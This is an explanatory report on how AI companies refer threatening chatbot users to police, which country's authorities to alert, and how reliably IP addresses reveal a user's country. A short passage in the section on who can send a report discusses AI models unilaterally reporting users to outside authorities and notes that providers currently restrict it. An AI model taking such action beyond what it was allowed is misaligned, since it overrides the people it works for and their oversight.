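# Which Country's Authorities an AI Service Should Alert When It Detects Danger

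## What happens now when an AI service detects a threat?

People sometimes tell a chatbot that they mean to hurt someone, and the company behind the chatbot sometimes tells the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both scan conversations for signs of danger, and both may report a user without a request from a court or the police. Such a report is called a *referral*. Deciding where to send it is fairly easy when everyone involved is in one country. It is harder when the user is in one country, the company runs the service from a second and hosts it in a third, and the victim is in a fourth. Someone then has to decide which country's police should get the report, and find and reach them in time.

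Much of what the public knows about these decisions comes from a case at OpenAI. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada, who had been writing about gun violence. Staff reviewed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police, then banned the account without contacting the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required (O’Leary, 2026). On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at the secondary school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account despite the ban.

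By coincidence, OpenAI met with the provincial government on 10 and 11 February to discuss regulation and a possible office in the province. Premier David Eby told reporters that the company raised no concern at either meeting, though the second took place a couple of hours after police had named the shooter (Castanet, *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge*). On 12 February, OpenAI asked Eby's principal secretary how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force. According to a provincial statement carried by Global News, officials forwarded the request to the province's director of policing, who connected the company with the police.

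This is the government's account, and Eby was angry when he gave it. O'Leary does not mention the request in her letter. She did promise, at the ministers' urging, to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, which suggests the company did not already have good ones.

The missing contact can't be blamed for the deaths, because the failure in June was the reviewers' decision not to refer the case, and by 12 February the shooter was already dead. But if the reviewers had decided to refer it, they would have had to get a report from San Francisco to whichever police covered a small town in northern British Columbia. Eight months later, the company was still asking a political aide how to reach the police.

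OpenAI has since changed its position. O'Leary wrote that under its newer criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised Solomon that the company would apply its new standards to cases it had flagged in the past, according to CityNews' *Eby says OpenAI’s Altman will apologize to Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026). Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026) reports that Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia has since sued the company in California, and the province's attorney general says OpenAI would not give her government the shooter's conversations, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

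### From flag to police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is the fullest published description of how a user's conversation reaches the authorities. The account is the company's own and omits error rates, but it sets out the order of events.

Software first flags accounts that may be breaking the rules, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares files with the fingerprints of known ones). Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case up for a closer look. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately.

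OpenAI decides separately whether to ban a user and whether to refer the case to the authorities, and it does not refer most bans for violence. Once the company closes an account, it can no longer see what the person does unless it catches a replacement account. In Van Rootselaar's case, it did not catch the second account until it was too late.

A small share of cases goes to an in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the risk against "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The test for a referral is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Since at least February 2026, OpenAI has applied this test flexibly, so a case can meet it even if the user has not specified the target, means and timing.

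It is less clear who makes the final decision. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls. Head Topics is a news aggregator that also gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so this detail needs some caution. It is consistent with OpenAI's post, which describes review by trained staff but does not specify who makes the final decision.

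OpenAI writes that "we notify law enforcement," but it does not specify which force, in which country, through what channel or how quickly.

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, divide the same path into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. At each stage they ask what has changed since the user typed the words. At detection, the company uses the text for a new purpose, searching it for risk as well as answering it. At review, a person reads it. At referral, the police receive the conversation, possibly with account details, and prosecutors may later use it to punish the writer. Cheon and colleagues argue that each change needs its own justification, so good grounds for preventing an attack do not automatically justify a prosecution.

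Their scheme also shows why the choice of country matters so much. A company can limit what it hands over, but choosing who receives it is close to the last thing the company controls. Once the police have the conversation, the receiving country's investigators, prosecutors and courts decide what happens to it under that country's law.

### Who can send the report

In the cases that have become public, the alert came from the *provider*, the company that runs the model and stores the conversation. Two other parties could send one, and they differ mostly in what they know.

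The model itself has only the text of the conversation and any tools connected to it. In an ordinary chat it cannot place a call or send an email. An agent with access to a mailbox or a telephone service might be able to do both, and the laboratories have had to decide whether to allow that. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models' behaviour, barred models from taking up the aim of enforcing law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is less absolute. Anthropic accepts there that reporting grave misconduct to outsiders without authorisation could be right in principle, but asks Claude to rule it out for now, on the grounds that the model's judgement is not yet good enough and that society has made no arrangements for such reports. So when people say that "the AI called the police",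 they nearly always mean that software raised a flag and employees contacted the police.

A *deployer* is a business that builds a provider's model into its own product, such as a counselling app or a shop's help desk. The deployer may have the customer's name, home address and telephone number, while the provider may receive only the text that passes through its model, under the deployer's account. A provider that notices a threat in that text can therefore know what a person is planning without knowing who or where the person is, and the deployer, which may have the address, may never read the conversation. It may be sensible for the provider to contact the deployer first, before either company tries to decide which police force to alert.

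A provider has more information when it runs the consumer chatbot itself. It has both the conversation and the account details, and it can look at behaviour across many conversations, which OpenAI describes as part of its review.

### Four acts that look alike

Public discussion tends to conflate several things a company might do when someone is in danger. These actions have different recipients, so knowing which country to contact for one may be no help with another.

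An emergency call goes to the local centre that answers emergency numbers and sends an ambulance or a patrol car. It is useful only if it arrives within minutes and reaches the centre covering the place where the danger is. A referral can go to any police force or other state authority, local or national, and may concern an attack that is still days away. In both cases, the company contacts the authorities first.

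In other cases, the police contact the company first. They already suspect someone and ask for data, and the company checks whether it may or must comply. OpenAI counts these requests separately, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 requests for content, and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. A request gives the company at least a starting point for working out which country is involved, because an authority has already come forward.

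Showing the user a helpline involves no authority. The service displays a number, preferably a local one, and the user decides whether to call it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and ChatGPT instead directs these users to crisis services. A service can also alert a private person. OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact, whom it may notify after a human review if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. It does not share the transcript with the contact.

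Anthropic mentions "imminent physical harm or death" in its policy on government requests, and Google discusses emergencies under a heading about requests for information. Someone skimming either passage could mistake it for a promise to warn the police. In both, the state has to ask first, so Cheon and colleagues did not count them as evidence about referrals.

### What the companies' policies disclose

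The study by Cheon and colleagues is the closest available to a survey of the rules. In October 2026 they collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and similar pages from six American companies and analysed 27 documents. Three evaluators, all co-authors, judged each company on eight points, such as how serious the danger must be, who decides, who receives the report and whether the user learns of it afterwards. All three initially agreed on 40 of the 48 judgements (83%). After settling which document prevails when two conflict, they redid seven judgements, which raised agreement to 41 (85%). The majority view decided the rest.

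The evaluators worked from the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but Cheon and colleagues concede that it does not show the guidelines are sound. One finding also depends on the rule for conflicting documents. OpenAI counts as limiting referrals to threats to life or physical safety only if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy, which reserves the right to share data with governments to protect property, among other purposes. If the privacy policy prevails, no company sets such a limit. All three evaluators did agree on the recipient for every company.

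| Company and chatbot | Recipient named in the policies | Who decides on a referral |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Law enforcement, for risks to others only | Trained staff |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Government, law enforcement and others | Not stated; "good-faith belief" |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Law enforcement | Not stated; "good-faith belief" |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Law enforcement, government authorities, affiliates and others | Not stated; "good-faith belief" |
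| Google (Gemini) | Not specified, beyond sharing "outside of Google" | Not stated; "good-faith belief" |
| xAI (Grok) | Not specified | Not stated |

Cheon and colleagues record no wording that specifies which country's authorities a company will alert. "Law enforcement" could mean the police where the user lives, the police where the victim lives, or the FBI. They also found no document in which a company varies its referral criteria by the user's jurisdiction.

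The companies may still have such rules, since the researchers read only public documents and, for OpenAI, used the American version. The researchers also had a different question about recipients. They asked whether dangers to others go to the police while self-harm goes to someone better suited to help. A company could keep an internal list of contacts by country that neither users nor police forces can consult. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether their criteria differ by jurisdiction. That would help, although a company could apply the same criteria everywhere and still send every report to authorities in Washington.

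O'Leary's letter contains the clearest commitment to a particular country's police, in this case Canada's. OpenAI made it sixteen days after the killings, at the request of Canadian ministers who had summoned the company to Ottawa. Other countries have no obvious way to get the same commitment except to ask for it.

### How many reports, and where they go

Earlier reports put OpenAI's referrals at 15 to 30 a year. On 30 October 2026, the company reported more than 200 in the third quarter alone. If the two numbers count the same thing, the annual rate has risen roughly thirty- to fifty-fold. OpenAI's looser criteria, better detection and the promised review of old cases could each account for part of the increase, but the published figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no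 earlier quarter for comparison and no number of users or conversations. The company also didn't report how many referrals led to arrests or which countries and agencies received them, so outsiders can't tell how many authorities were alerted.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report may provide more data. The company will publish it in early 2027, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to breaking down referrals by country in the report.

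US law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. For threats of violence, US law permits disclosure in an emergency but does not require it, and each company decides which authority to alert.

Alerting the authorities can go smoothly when everyone involved is in the same country, as a case from Florida shows. In September 2026, a woman there wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. According to Cheon and colleagues' summary of press reports, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, the company notified law enforcement, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. The woman, the sheriff's office and Anthropic were all in the United States, so Anthropic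 did not have to find a foreign authority. It is much harder to say whether the arrest prevented anything. The woman has said she used Claude as a diary, according to a Cybernews headline that the study cites, and Cheon and colleagues observe that some laws on threats assume that the threat was communicated to another person or that another person could have seen it.

In a Brazilian case described by Rijo, OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police in the state of Espírito Santo then arrested the man, whom they accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and complains that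 OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

Rijo's source for the story is indirect, a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC, but OpenAI itself linked to that report as evidence that its third-quarter referrals were disrupting violent plots. If the 54 days were consecutive, the arrest was around 20 June, so this referral cannot have been one of the 200. Assuming the account is right, OpenAI told US authorities about a man and a child who were both in Brazil, and left American officials to find the right authorities there. After Tumbler Ridge, it had sought out the Canadian police itself. Its published policies do not explain why it handled the two cases differently.

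## Which country has the best claim to be told?

Suppose a Brazilian citizen living in Portugal tells a chatbot that he is going to kill a Canadian woman who lives in Japan. An American company runs the chatbot on servers in Ireland. Six countries have some link to the case, and the company has to decide whose authorities to alert.

Each link is a *connecting factor*, a fact that ties a case to a country. The user is a Brazilian national in Portugal. The victim is a Canadian national in Japan, where he means to attack her. The provider is established in the United States, and its servers are in Ireland. The place of the expected harm and the victim's location are usually the same, but they are separate factors. If he instead plans to attack her at a conference in Seoul next month, she is in Japan today but the harm would happen in South Korea.

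### The claims that international law recognises

The law of *jurisdiction* is a natural place to look for an answer, because states have long argued about who may deal with crimes that cross borders. Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules, judge people under them and enforce them. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, treats these as separate powers because their limits differ so much. A state can often make laws about what people do abroad and try them for it if they later come within its reach, but it may not send its police abroad to stop them unless the other state consents.

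The leading case arose in 1926, when the French steamship *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, and France objected. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey on the casting vote of the court's president. The judges reasoned that the offence required both the negligence on the French ship and its effect on the Turkish one, so each country could prosecute the whole offence. A threat typed in one country and carried out in another is divided between the two in much the same way.

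Under the same judgment, a state may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. Kamminga calls such enforcement "absolutely unlawful" without the host's consent. When Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation. But consent can be quite informal. Police often make inquiries abroad through contacts between forces, with no formal agreement between the states.

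To make law for conduct abroad, a state needs a sufficient connection to it. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body that codifies international law, set out the usual connections:

- Territory is the primary basis in criminal law. It reaches further than it sounds, because a state can claim an offence if one element of it happened on its soil.
- Under the effects doctrine, a state claims jurisdiction over conduct that took place wholly abroad but had substantial effects at home. Kamminga finds it mostly in commercial disputes, while the Commission noted that states had begun to use it in criminal cases.
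- A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. Common-law countries tend to reserve this for very serious crimes.
- Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality was once controversial. It now meets less opposition, at least for some kinds of offence, such as terrorism.
- The protective principle covers threats from abroad to a state's essential interests, such as its national security.

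Kamminga adds universal jurisdiction, under which any state may prosecute crimes such as genocide and torture, but it will seldom matter when one person threatens another.

In the opening example, Japan has a claim based on territory, Brazil on the man's nationality and Canada on the woman's. Portugal also has a territorial claim if threatening or preparing a murder abroad is a crime there. The United States can regulate what the company discloses because it has authority over the company, but that gives it no claim over the killing itself. Ireland has the weakest connection. It could argue that part of the conversation took place in Ireland, but neither the man nor the woman is there.

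At least three of these claims could be valid at once, and international law does not rank them. Kamminga observes that the principles overlap and that states pick whichever suit their policies. The Commission recognised that a state's claim over events abroad usually coincides with another state's and asked which should have priority, but it had taken the topic no further by 2020.

A country can also have a valid claim without the power to act on it. The Commission cites national courts that upheld their jurisdiction even though the state could not enforce it, including Germany's Federal Court of Justice in a case about Holocaust denial on the internet. Canada might be entitled to try a man for killing a Canadian in Japan but have no way to prevent the killing.

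More basically, the law of jurisdiction can't determine which country to alert, because it binds states. A company that emails the police in Tokyo is not exercising state power in Japan, so that law neither forbids nor requires the email. Privacy and disclosure laws limit what the company may send.

### Who could stop it?

Doctors and therapists face a similar choice when a patient threatens someone, but American health-privacy law gives them a different test. Under 45 C.F.R. § 164.512(j), a health-care provider may disclose confidential information if it believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. The recipient must be someone "reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat", and the US health department (HHS) gives the police, family members and the target of the threat as examples. According to HHS Office for Civil Rights' *What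 constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat*, the office would not second-guess a professional's good-faith belief that the danger justified disclosure.

The rule permits disclosure but does not require it, and any disclosure must also comply with other law and professional ethics. It governs health-care organisations, so an ordinary chatbot company cannot rely on it. Cheon and colleagues use it only as a benchmark for a justifiable referral. The rule does not address the choice between countries, but its test can easily be extended to ask which authority can reach the attacker or the victim in time. In the example, the police in Japan can protect the woman and the police in Portugal can find the man. Authorities in the other four countries can do little except pass the message on.

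There is a good case for putting prevention before jurisdiction, because the harm has not happened yet. States can argue for months over who should try a suspect, but a warning after the attack is useless. Choosing the country that can prevent the harm also fits the strictest part of international law. Several states may legislate for the same act, but only Japan's police may operate in Japan unless Japan agrees. A company can also make this choice without knowing anyone's nationality, which chatbot users have little reason to mention.

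The objections to this test are serious, however. A therapist may know the patient's family and the local police, but a reviewer in San Francisco may know nothing about the police in a Brazilian state, and may conclude that the most able authority is the one whose number the company already has. Reports would then go to the FBI by default, roughly as OpenAI's report about the Brazilian farmer did.

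The health rule also has safeguards that the companies have not matched. A clinician must disclose no more than necessary, and patients can later ask for an account of such disclosures. Cheon and colleagues found no AI company that promises to tell users about a referral afterwards. A company that borrows the rule's wide choice of recipients without these safeguards is applying the rule selectively.

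Legal authority also matters to prevention. If what the user wrote is not a crime where he is, the local police may be able to find him but have no power to hold him. A company also can't put prevention first where the law already specifies whom to alert, as European Union law does in some cases by defining the state concerned. Alerting police who can stop a user also gives them an opportunity to mistreat him.

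These objections limit the test, but they don't make nationality or the provider's headquarters a better guide. They suggest that "able" should mean legally as well as physically able, and that a company needs to collect police contacts before an emergency. Where the law leaves the choice open, the company should first alert the authorities best able to prevent the harm. Jurisdiction matters more afterwards, when someone has to investigate and prosecute.

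| Connecting factor | Legal claim it supports | What authorities there can do before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Place of expected harm | Territory or effects | Guard the place and intercept the attacker |
| Victim's location | Territory, if the harm happens there | Warn, move or protect the victim |
| User's location | Territory, if the threat or preparation is a crime there | Find and question the user, perhaps seize weapons |
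| User's nationality | Nationality | Little while the user is abroad |
| Victim's nationality | Nationality of the victim | Little while the victim is abroad |
| Provider's establishment | Authority over the company | Relay the report, or order the company to produce data |
| Server location | Authority over the machines and their operator | Usually nothing that affects the attack |

### Four cases

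Suppose a man in Geneva writes that he will shoot his former partner tonight at her flat in Annemasse, a French town just across the border. French police can get her out of the flat, and Geneva's police can look for him. Neither force can do the other's job without permission, so the company should tell both. If it has time for only one call, it should probably choose the police near the woman, because it knows where she is and the man may already have left. Alerting authorities in the United States, where the company is based, would add delay, because they could only relay the message and the man has just a few kilometres to drive. The location of the servers is also irrelevant, because it doesn't change which police can help.

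Travel creates a different problem, because the user's location may soon be out of date. Suppose a man who lives in Leeds is on a work trip to Bangkok, and writes that he will kill his brother in Leeds when he gets home on Friday. Police in Bangkok can question him before he flies, but may have no grounds to hold him over a threat against someone in England. Police in Leeds can warn the brother and arrange for officers to meet the plane.

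The man's nationality seems to point to the right country only if he is British. A Polish citizen who lived in Leeds would be just as dangerous to his brother, and the police in Warsaw could do very little about it. The location of the servers is an even worse guide. If the provider handles his messages at a data centre in Singapore while he is in Bangkok, the server location could point to a country that neither brother has ever visited.

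An offender can commit a remote crime without traveling to the victim's country. In sextortion, for example, the offender threatens to publish sexual images of someone unless the victim pays or sends more. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help him write such threats to a teenager on another continent. The country where the harm occurs has a strong legal claim, and its police can reach the child and tell the parents. But only police near the user can arrest him and take the devices that hold the images. If he has victims in several countries, his location may be the only thing the cases have in common. Police in both places can help, so here too one report may not be enough.

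A cyberattack on a hospital is a harder case because arresting the attacker may not stop software already inside the network. The hospital's own security staff may be best able to prevent the damage, since they can disconnect its systems. It therefore makes sense to warn the hospital as well as the police, and HHS's examples of suitable recipients include the target of a threat. The hospital's country can base its claim on the attack's effects there, and perhaps on the protective principle, which the International Law Commission thought might be particularly relevant to new types of cybercrime.

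This is also a rare case in which server location helps decide which country to alert. If the hospital keeps its patient records in a data centre abroad, the staff and authorities there may be able to block the attack. The location of the AI company's servers is still irrelevant.

Governments have written a treaty for cooperation on such crimes, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, but companies cannot count on it yet. By the spring of 2026, 75 countries had signed it, according to VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) still described it as untested that November.

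Finally, a user may write that he has bought a rifle and will shoot people somewhere crowded, without saying where or when. The service then cannot choose a country by the place of harm or by any factor that depends on a victim. Only the user's location remains, and the police there can at least find out whether he has the rifle.

American rules differ on whether a professional could disclose such a threat. California's rules for psychotherapists refer to a reasonably identifiable or foreseeable victim. The federal health-privacy rule has no such requirement and covers threats to the public. Cheon and colleagues would normally want an identifiable target before an AI company refers a user, but they allow a narrow exception. It applies only if the user has revealed concrete means and preparations, and a human reviewer has confirmed that he intends an attack and could realistically carry it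 out. If he already had a rifle, that would count towards the exception but would not be enough alone.

If the company can't work out where he is either, it may have to fall back on alerting its home authority, which can at least demand records that might locate him. The location of the company's servers is a poor substitute, even when it knows little else. It chose those sites for reasons such as cost and capacity, so a man with a rifle in Nairobi may be using a server in Virginia.

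## How well does an IP address show where someone is?

To alert the police near a user, a company has to know where the user is. If the user hasn't said, the first clue is usually their IP address, the number online services use to send data back to the user's connection. *IP geolocation* means estimating a device's location from that number.

An IP address helped police find a man in South Korea in late 2026. On 24 November the man, angry at Claude's answers, threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent his messages and some user information to the FBI, which asked South Korea's National Police Agency for help. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026), Korean investigators traced the IP address, checked it alongside other details and identified his home in Namyangju, near Seoul. Officers searched it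 on 2 December and found no explosives. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* adds that a tactical unit went with them in case of an emergency. The man told police he had been swearing at the AI as a joke.

It is unclear whether Anthropic gave the FBI the IP address, or which of them worked out that the man was in South Korea. Someone had to identify the country before anyone could look for his apartment, and an IP address is much better evidence of which country a person is in than of which apartment.

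### How geolocation works

Regional registries hand out blocks of IP addresses to internet providers and other organisations, and record who holds each block and in which country. These records can mislead, because a company registered in one country may use its addresses in another. Network operators can also publish *geofeeds*, lists that match their own blocks with places. Routing data shows which network currently carries a block's traffic. Router names sometimes contain a city or airport code, which *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) also uses as a clue.

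Network delay can be used to check an IP address's supposed location, because it limits how far away the device can be. Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, assume that a signal travels about 204 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a device's reply reaches a measuring station after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most five milliseconds each way, so the device is no more than about 1,020 kilometres from the station. Each station's measurement gives a circle on the map, and the device must be where the circles overlap. Weinberg et al. (2018) give the example of something within 500 kilometres of Bourges in France, 500 kilometres of Cromer in England and 800 kilometres of Randers in Denmark, which puts it roughly in Belgium. Congestion and detours make the circles larger and less useful, but the device is still inside them.

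An app with permission to read a phone's location can record it together with the phone's IP address. A database company that obtains enough of these pairs can learn where people use a particular block of IP addresses.

Commercial databases, such as those of MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP, combine several of these clues. They usually assign one location to a whole block of addresses, so every user in the block gets the same estimate. *Longitudinal Study of an IP Geolocation Database* (2021) notes that many blocks in MaxMind's free database had only a country listed.

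### How often is the country right?

In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) ran the test that comes closest to an ordinary user's situation. They compared four databases with 37,302 observations they gathered from 175 countries in February and March 2026. About two-fifths of the observations came from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose hosts report their coordinates. The rest came from schools in 27 countries whose coordinates UNICEF's Giga project holds.

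Each database placed fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. They were much less accurate at locating observations within a country. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed connections, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile networks. In Africa, 66% to 72% of the estimates were wrong by more than 100 kilometres, compared with 9% to 20% in Europe. Most of the mobile observations came from Giga's schools, which are largely in poorer countries, so regional differences may explain part of the gap between mobile and fixed connections.

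The 1% figure probably makes IP location look more accurate than it is. To get reliable locations, Nabi and colleagues removed any address that appeared at more than one device or school, because it might belong to a shared connection or a service that hides its users. RIPE Atlas also publishes its devices' locations, so a database company could copy them, as Marques and Gasser point out.

Servers are harder to locate. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) tested the same four companies' databases that September on servers that network operators open to the public for checking connections. They checked the databases against the operators' published locations, after discarding any that delay measurements ruled out. For addresses in the older IPv4 format, IPinfo's database had the right country 96% of the time, while the other three were right 56% to 65% of the time. Both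 researchers work for IPinfo and used its network to decide which locations to keep, so someone else should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

Marques and Gasser, who also work for IPinfo, checked only whether each estimate was physically possible given the measured delays. On 30 June 2026, 1.3% to 6.4% of country estimates were impossible for IPv4 addresses, and 11% to 19% were impossible for addresses in the newer IPv6 format. If the measuring stations were where their hosts said they were, these are minimum error rates, because a possible estimate can still be wrong. But many of the addresses belonged to routers and large websites, and the data suggested that internet providers' addresses were easier to locate.

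| Study and address format | Addresses tested | Country | Region | City or coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi and colleagues, both formats | Measuring devices and schools | Over 99% right | Not reported | Median error 3–16 km fixed, 179–207 km mobile |
| Leung and Gasser, IPv4 | Public test servers | 56–96% right | 21–85% right | City 16–78% right |
| Leung and Gasser, IPv6 | Public test servers | 52–69% right | 21–57% right | City 15–48% right |
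| Marques and Gasser, IPv4 | Mixed, including routers | 94–99% possible | Not reported | Coordinates 89–98% possible |
| Marques and Gasser, IPv6 | Mixed, including routers | 81–89% possible | Not reported | Coordinates 71–85% possible |

The best available estimate is that an IP address gives the correct country over 99% of the time for people on ordinary home connections. The results for servers matter when the user reaches the chatbot through someone else's server.

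### When the address isn't the user's

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through the VPN company's server, so the chatbot company sees that server's address instead of the user's. If a man in Warsaw chooses a server in Toronto, even a perfect IP location database will put him in Canada.

The server may not be in Toronto either. When Weinberg et al. tested 2,269 servers from seven VPN services, at least a third were not in the advertised country. The forum post *IPinfo: Should You Trust Your VPN Location?* quotes a later IPinfo report that 17 of 20 services sent traffic out through a country other than the one they claimed. Widely used databases also put about 8,000 of some 150,000 VPN addresses in the wrong country. IPinfo blames records in which operators declare their own locations, because databases copy the mistakes in them. IPinfo has an interest in this conclusion,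 since it sells a competing database based partly on its own measurements.

Tor, an anonymity network, passes traffic through several volunteers' computers, and the chatbot company sees only the last one. The company can infer almost nothing about the user's country from that computer's location. Privacy relays, such as Apple's iCloud Private Relay, also replace the user's address, but Apple's normally substitutes one from the same country, so it interferes much less with identifying the user's country than with finding their home.

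Many people's IP addresses suggest the wrong location even though they aren't trying to hide. Mobile operators often put many customers behind one shared address, at a gateway that may be hundreds of kilometres from some of them. About 70% of the blocks of mobile addresses that Nabi and colleagues examined covered places more than 100 kilometres apart. To identify one customer behind a shared address, the operator may need the exact time of the connection and its port number, which distinguishes it from other connections.

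Roaming can make someone appear to be in the wrong country. A traveller's mobile data often goes through his home operator before it reaches the internet, so the man from Leeds in the earlier example could appear to be in Britain while he is in Bangkok. On the hotel's wi-fi, he would appear to be in Thailand. Company networks can have a similar effect, because an employee in Lagos may connect through head office in London.

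Satellite internet can produce large location errors even when nobody is travelling, because the traffic may join the ordinary internet in another country. In Nabi and colleagues' study, MaxMind and IP2Location each placed 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States, about 14% of all the study's satellite observations. An overall error rate below 1% is therefore a poor guide to how accurately these services locate someone on a Pacific island.

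Databases also go out of date when organisations sell, lease or reassign addresses. In Marques and Gasser's study, IPinfo released new data daily and DB-IP monthly. A reviewer who looks up an address weeks after a conversation should use the database and the internet provider's customer records as they stood at the time of the conversation.

If the user is talking to a deployer's product, the provider may not have his IP address. His phone sends his message to the deployer's server, which passes it to the provider's model, so the provider sees the address of that server, often in a rented data centre. A teenager in Kenya who uses a counselling app hosted in Ireland would appear to be in Ireland, and so would every other user of the app.

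A better geolocation database can't fix this, because the provider never received the user's IP address. The deployer would have to pass on the address or the user's country, or attach an anonymous identifier to each message so the provider could ask the deployer about that user later.

### What else might the company know?

A provider that runs its own chatbot may have other evidence of where a user is, some of it current and some from when he opened the account.

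| Evidence | What it can prove | How old it may be | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device location | Where the phone or computer is, sometimes to within metres | Seconds, or longer if the device saved it | The user can refuse permission or fake it |
| Phone number | Which country issued the number | Years, if the company checked it only at sign-up | People keep numbers after moving, or rent foreign ones |
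| Billing address | Where the payer claimed to live | Since the last card update, perhaps years | A parent or employer may be paying |
| Account country | What the user chose, or where he seemed to be at sign-up | Years | It may never change after he moves |
| Time zone | Which zone the device uses | Usually the current session | Many countries share a zone, and users can change it |

Device location is the only item here that can lead an officer to a building. The phone number and billing address are better evidence of where someone is based than of where he is today, but they could still help police find his family or the home he will return to.

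A device's time zone is weak evidence of location on its own, but it can help catch errors in the location suggested by an IP address. A VPN changes the visible IP address but does not normally change the device's clock. If the address is in New York and the device is set to Seoul time, the company has good reason to doubt that the user is in New York. The user may be a Korean visitor who never changed the clock, but noticing the conflict makes that easier to check.

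Several clues about a person's location can agree and still be wrong if they all date from before the person moved. A student who moved from India to Germany may still have an Indian phone number, an Indian payment card and an account he opened in Delhi. A recent IP address from a German home connection should usually count for more, because it reflects where he is now.

Given time, investigators can sometimes work out where users are from even when they try to hide it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company traced to Russia, although the people behind the campaign had tried to conceal their Russian origins. A reviewer handling a threat of violence may have only minutes to do the same.

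### Two wrong countries in 200 referrals

OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter, which Rijo reported, make a realistic example. If the company chose the country by IP address alone and was right 99% of the time, 200 referrals would produce about two wrong countries:

200 × 0.01 = 2

This assumes that the people it refers resemble the people in the accuracy studies, but Nabi and colleagues deliberately left out many of the addresses that would have caused trouble. Suppose instead that a share *h* of the 200 users connect through a server in another country, and the company believes what the address suggests. It gets all of those users wrong, plus 1% of the rest:

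wrong countries = 200 × [*h* + 0.01 × (1 − *h*)]

If 2% of users hide their location, the number of referrals sent to the wrong country rises from two to about six in 200. If 10% do, it rises to about 22, or more than one in ten. Twenty of these errors would remain even if the database were perfectly accurate.

Companies have not published how many of the users they report to authorities hide their location. Someone planning a murder has a reason to hide it, so the share could be higher than among ordinary users. But many threats are impulsive. The man in Namyangju later said he had been joking, and he probably wasn't hiding behind a foreign server, because investigators traced his IP address to his apartment.

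The calculation is also too pessimistic, because it assumes that everyone who hides their location will be placed in the wrong country. Some VPN users choose a server in their own country, perhaps because it is faster. Companies can also recognise many VPN addresses, and Tor publishes a list of the computers where its traffic comes out. If a company recognises such an address, it can treat the user's country as unknown and look for other evidence, rather than send the conversation to the wrong police force.

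A company shouldn't treat VPN use as a sign that someone is dangerous. DW's *Anything but safe* (2025) describes the risks VPNs pose to people in authoritarian states, who may need them to read banned news. Using a VPN makes an IP address weaker evidence of where someone is, but it has little bearing on whether they mean what they wrote.

### From a country to a front door

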